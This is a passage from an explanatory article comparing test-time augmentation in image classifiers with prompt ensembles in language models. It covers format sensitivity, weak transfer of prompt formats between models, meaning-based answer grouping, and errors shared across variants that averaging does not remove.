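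Training also differs, since most of the image classifiers that benefited from TTA had seen flips and crops in training. Language models see many layouts in training, but developers seldom vary the layout of one question systematically, so an unusual format may be as unfamiliar to a language model as the rotated images were to Medeiros's models. Researchers are now trying to remove this sensitivity to format through training, and *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) examines which training strategies work. If they succeed, prompt ensembles will help less, just as averaging over flips does not help a classifier that is already invariant to them.

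Prompt policies also seem to transfer between models less well than image policies. The image policies that Molchanov and colleagues found by search improved networks that were not used in the search. Sclar and colleagues found that a prompt format's performance on one model correlated only weakly with its performance on another, so a set of prompts chosen on a small model may suit a large one poorly.

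Comparing free-text answers requires a rule for deciding when two of them mean the same thing. Yang and colleagues describe a 2023 approach that uses a second language model to group answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. This takes more computation, and grouping mistakes distort the confidence estimate. Token averaging needs no grouping, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

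In both domains, averaging does not remove errors shared across the variants. If a model has learned a false date, it may give that date for every wording of the question, and the unanimous vote then gives the wrong answer a confidence of 100 percent.
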